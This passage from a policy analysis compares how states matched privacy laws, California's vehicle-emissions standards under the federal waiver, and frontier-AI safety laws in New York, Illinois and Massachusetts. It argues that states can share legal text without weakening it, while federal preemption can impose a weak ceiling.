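The template did not stop later states from going further. Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's 2024 law, told The Record that she started from Delaware's text and strengthened it. Lobbyists told her that consistency would make compliance easier. This persuaded her at first, but less so when she considered how companies already adapted to rules in both the United States and Europe. Maryland's law limits the data that companies may collect and bans the sale of sensitive data.

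Other states have added protections since. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that Oregon, Connecticut and even Virginia had banned the sale of some kinds of sensitive data. Twelve states now require companies to honor a browser setting that opts a person out of targeted advertising and data sales. Lock-in was only partial, because some states that had adopted weak texts later improved them.

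The template did more harm in Congress. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union had warned in 2024 that copied state laws were creating a "false sense of consensus around weak bills". In April 2026, House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act, which would replace the states' comprehensive privacy laws with a federal standard (Duball, *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*). Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the draft most resembled the Virginia and Kentucky laws (CyberScoop, *House Republicans release national privacy legislation*).

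Fitzgerald, deputy director of EPIC, went further, saying the bill was weaker than the weakest state law and would make that standard a national ceiling. Its supporters called it a successful model that Republican and Democratic states had already adopted, using the number of states that had copied the model as an argument for preemption. The bill's sponsors used text the states had developed to limit what states could do.

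That outcome wasn't inevitable. In 2022, a House committee approved a stronger bipartisan privacy bill by 53–2, though Congress never enacted it. Kerry (2026) notes in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy* that the 2026 draft departs significantly from earlier bipartisan bills. Fitzgerald also listed eight federal laws on privacy and related subjects that set floors, and said they had not led to a wave of state laws. Her evidence suggests Congress could set a floor for AI without causing the patchwork that companies fear.

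On privacy, most states copied a text much weaker than California's, but New York and Illinois copied California's frontier AI law, and Illinois added to it. The privacy precedent therefore gives more reason to worry about what Congress might do with a shared text than about the text the states have chosen so far.

### Car emissions and the federal waiver

California's car standards show the danger of depending on a single legal permission, the federal waiver that lets California set its own rules. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act lets other states adopt California's standards only if theirs are identical, so those states must choose between the federal rules and California's.

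In 1990, New York became the first state to use Section 177, adopting standards that began with 1993 models (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025). Massachusetts's standards began with 1995 models, Vermont's with 2000 models and Maine's with 2001 models (California Air Resources Board, *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177*, 2021). Eventually 17 states relied on California's waivers to set stricter rules of their own.

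The shared standards had far more influence than California could have had alone. California accounted for 11% of the country's new car sales in 2021. The states that have adopted its recent rules account for 40.7% of new registrations of cars and light trucks, according to Alston & Bird's *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026). The case also shows that states do not always settle on what industry accepts. They copied a standard stricter than the federal one, and major carmakers later lobbied against it.

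Matching also made one state's withdrawal less important. Virginia adopted California's rules in 2021, but Governor Youngkin announced in June 2024 that the state would leave the program at the end of that year, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *The Advanced Clean Cars II Controversy*. The standards remained in place in other states.

In May 2025 Congress revoked the waiver for California's Advanced Clean Cars II rule, which would have required all new cars to be zero-emission by 2035, and two waivers for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Twelve other states had adopted the car rules, and they all lost the federal permission their rules depended on.

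As a result, Washington state paused parts of its copied rules in June 2025 and later extended the pause to June 2026, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Manufacturer guidance update*. Vermont and Oregon also took steps to stop enforcing some of theirs. California readopted its earlier car standards and, with ten other states, sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation and that Congress had used the wrong procedure. The suit is still pending.

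The Environmental Protection Agency then tried, in June 2026, to use the same procedure on four more waivers, one of them from 2009, by reclassifying them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). A federal judge blocked the attempt on September 2. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that success would have indefinitely barred California from regulating tailpipe emissions and made it hard for a future president to restore that power.

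States kept the policies that did not need a waiver. Inside Climate News' *As California’s Emissions Rules Faces Court Battles, States Scramble* reports that New York added $53 million to a voucher program for electric trucks and Washington set aside $126 million for electric trucks and chargers. Washington and Oregon also had clean-fuel standards, which rest on different legal authority. These policies partly replace the rules that need a waiver, and some cost public money. Rhode Island's environmental director said the state's tight budget would make such incentives hard to justify.

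State AI laws are less vulnerable than the car rules because they do not depend on a federal waiver. Congress would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to override them, and in 2025 senators removed a broad moratorium on them from a bill that needed only a simple majority. The car precedent would still be relevant if Congress passed an AI law that lets a federal agency decide which state rules may continue. States that relied on the same federal approval could then lose their laws together.

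### What the AI cases shared and lost

Comparing the efforts to match AI laws shows that states can share a text without weakening it.

| Case | What states shared | What they lost | What they added | Who supported the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI laws | A draft duty to prevent discrimination | The duty, when Colorado replaced its law | Stronger rules on human review in Colorado | Nearly all Colorado legislators and Governor Polis |
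| Insurance bulletin | Guidance on existing law | Little, because it created few new duties | Separate rules in Colorado and some other states | Insurance commissioners |
| New York's RAISE Act | California's definitions and most of its duties | The release ban and higher fines | A 72-hour reporting deadline and a new office | Governor Hochul and technology lobbyists; the sponsors accepted it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Most of the California and New York texts | New York's more detailed framework wording | Annual independent audits | OpenAI, Anthropic and nearly all legislators |
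| Massachusetts bill, still pending | The same thresholds and most of the same duties | The 72-hour deadline | Independent evaluations and public risk reports | Anthropic and the state Senate; OpenAI and Google opposed it |

Illinois's audit requirement weakens the claim that states can pass only what industry accepts. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the requirement as premature. Illinois passed it anyway, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The support of the leading developers may matter more than agreement across the industry. If so, the Massachusetts bill is a harder test, because those two developers disagree about it.

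### Shared definitions and shared limits

People use "harmonization" to mean two things. One is shared definitions, where states use the same terms, thresholds and forms. The other is a shared limit on strictness, where no state requires more than the others, either because federal law forbids it or because companies and governors resist it.

Shared definitions reduce what companies spend on handling differences between state laws, while shared limits save them money mostly by sparing them duties that a state would otherwise impose. Most of New York's major cuts moved its law toward a shared limit.

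Some provisions both make a state's law stricter and change a shared definition, such as adding the theft of model weights to the list of incidents. If the state writes the addition as a separate duty, a court is more likely to be able to strike it down without damaging the rest of the law.

The car rules combined the two kinds of matching. States used the same definitions and adopted strict duties, but federal law barred the states that copied California from going further than it did. State AI laws have no such restriction. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to go further than California by setting substantive standards for an adequate safety framework. It cites one company's statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input" as a promise too vague to audit. A state could require a firm commitment to outside testing while keeping California's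 definition of a frontier developer. Companies would then have one more duty, but they wouldn't have to work out again whether they are covered.
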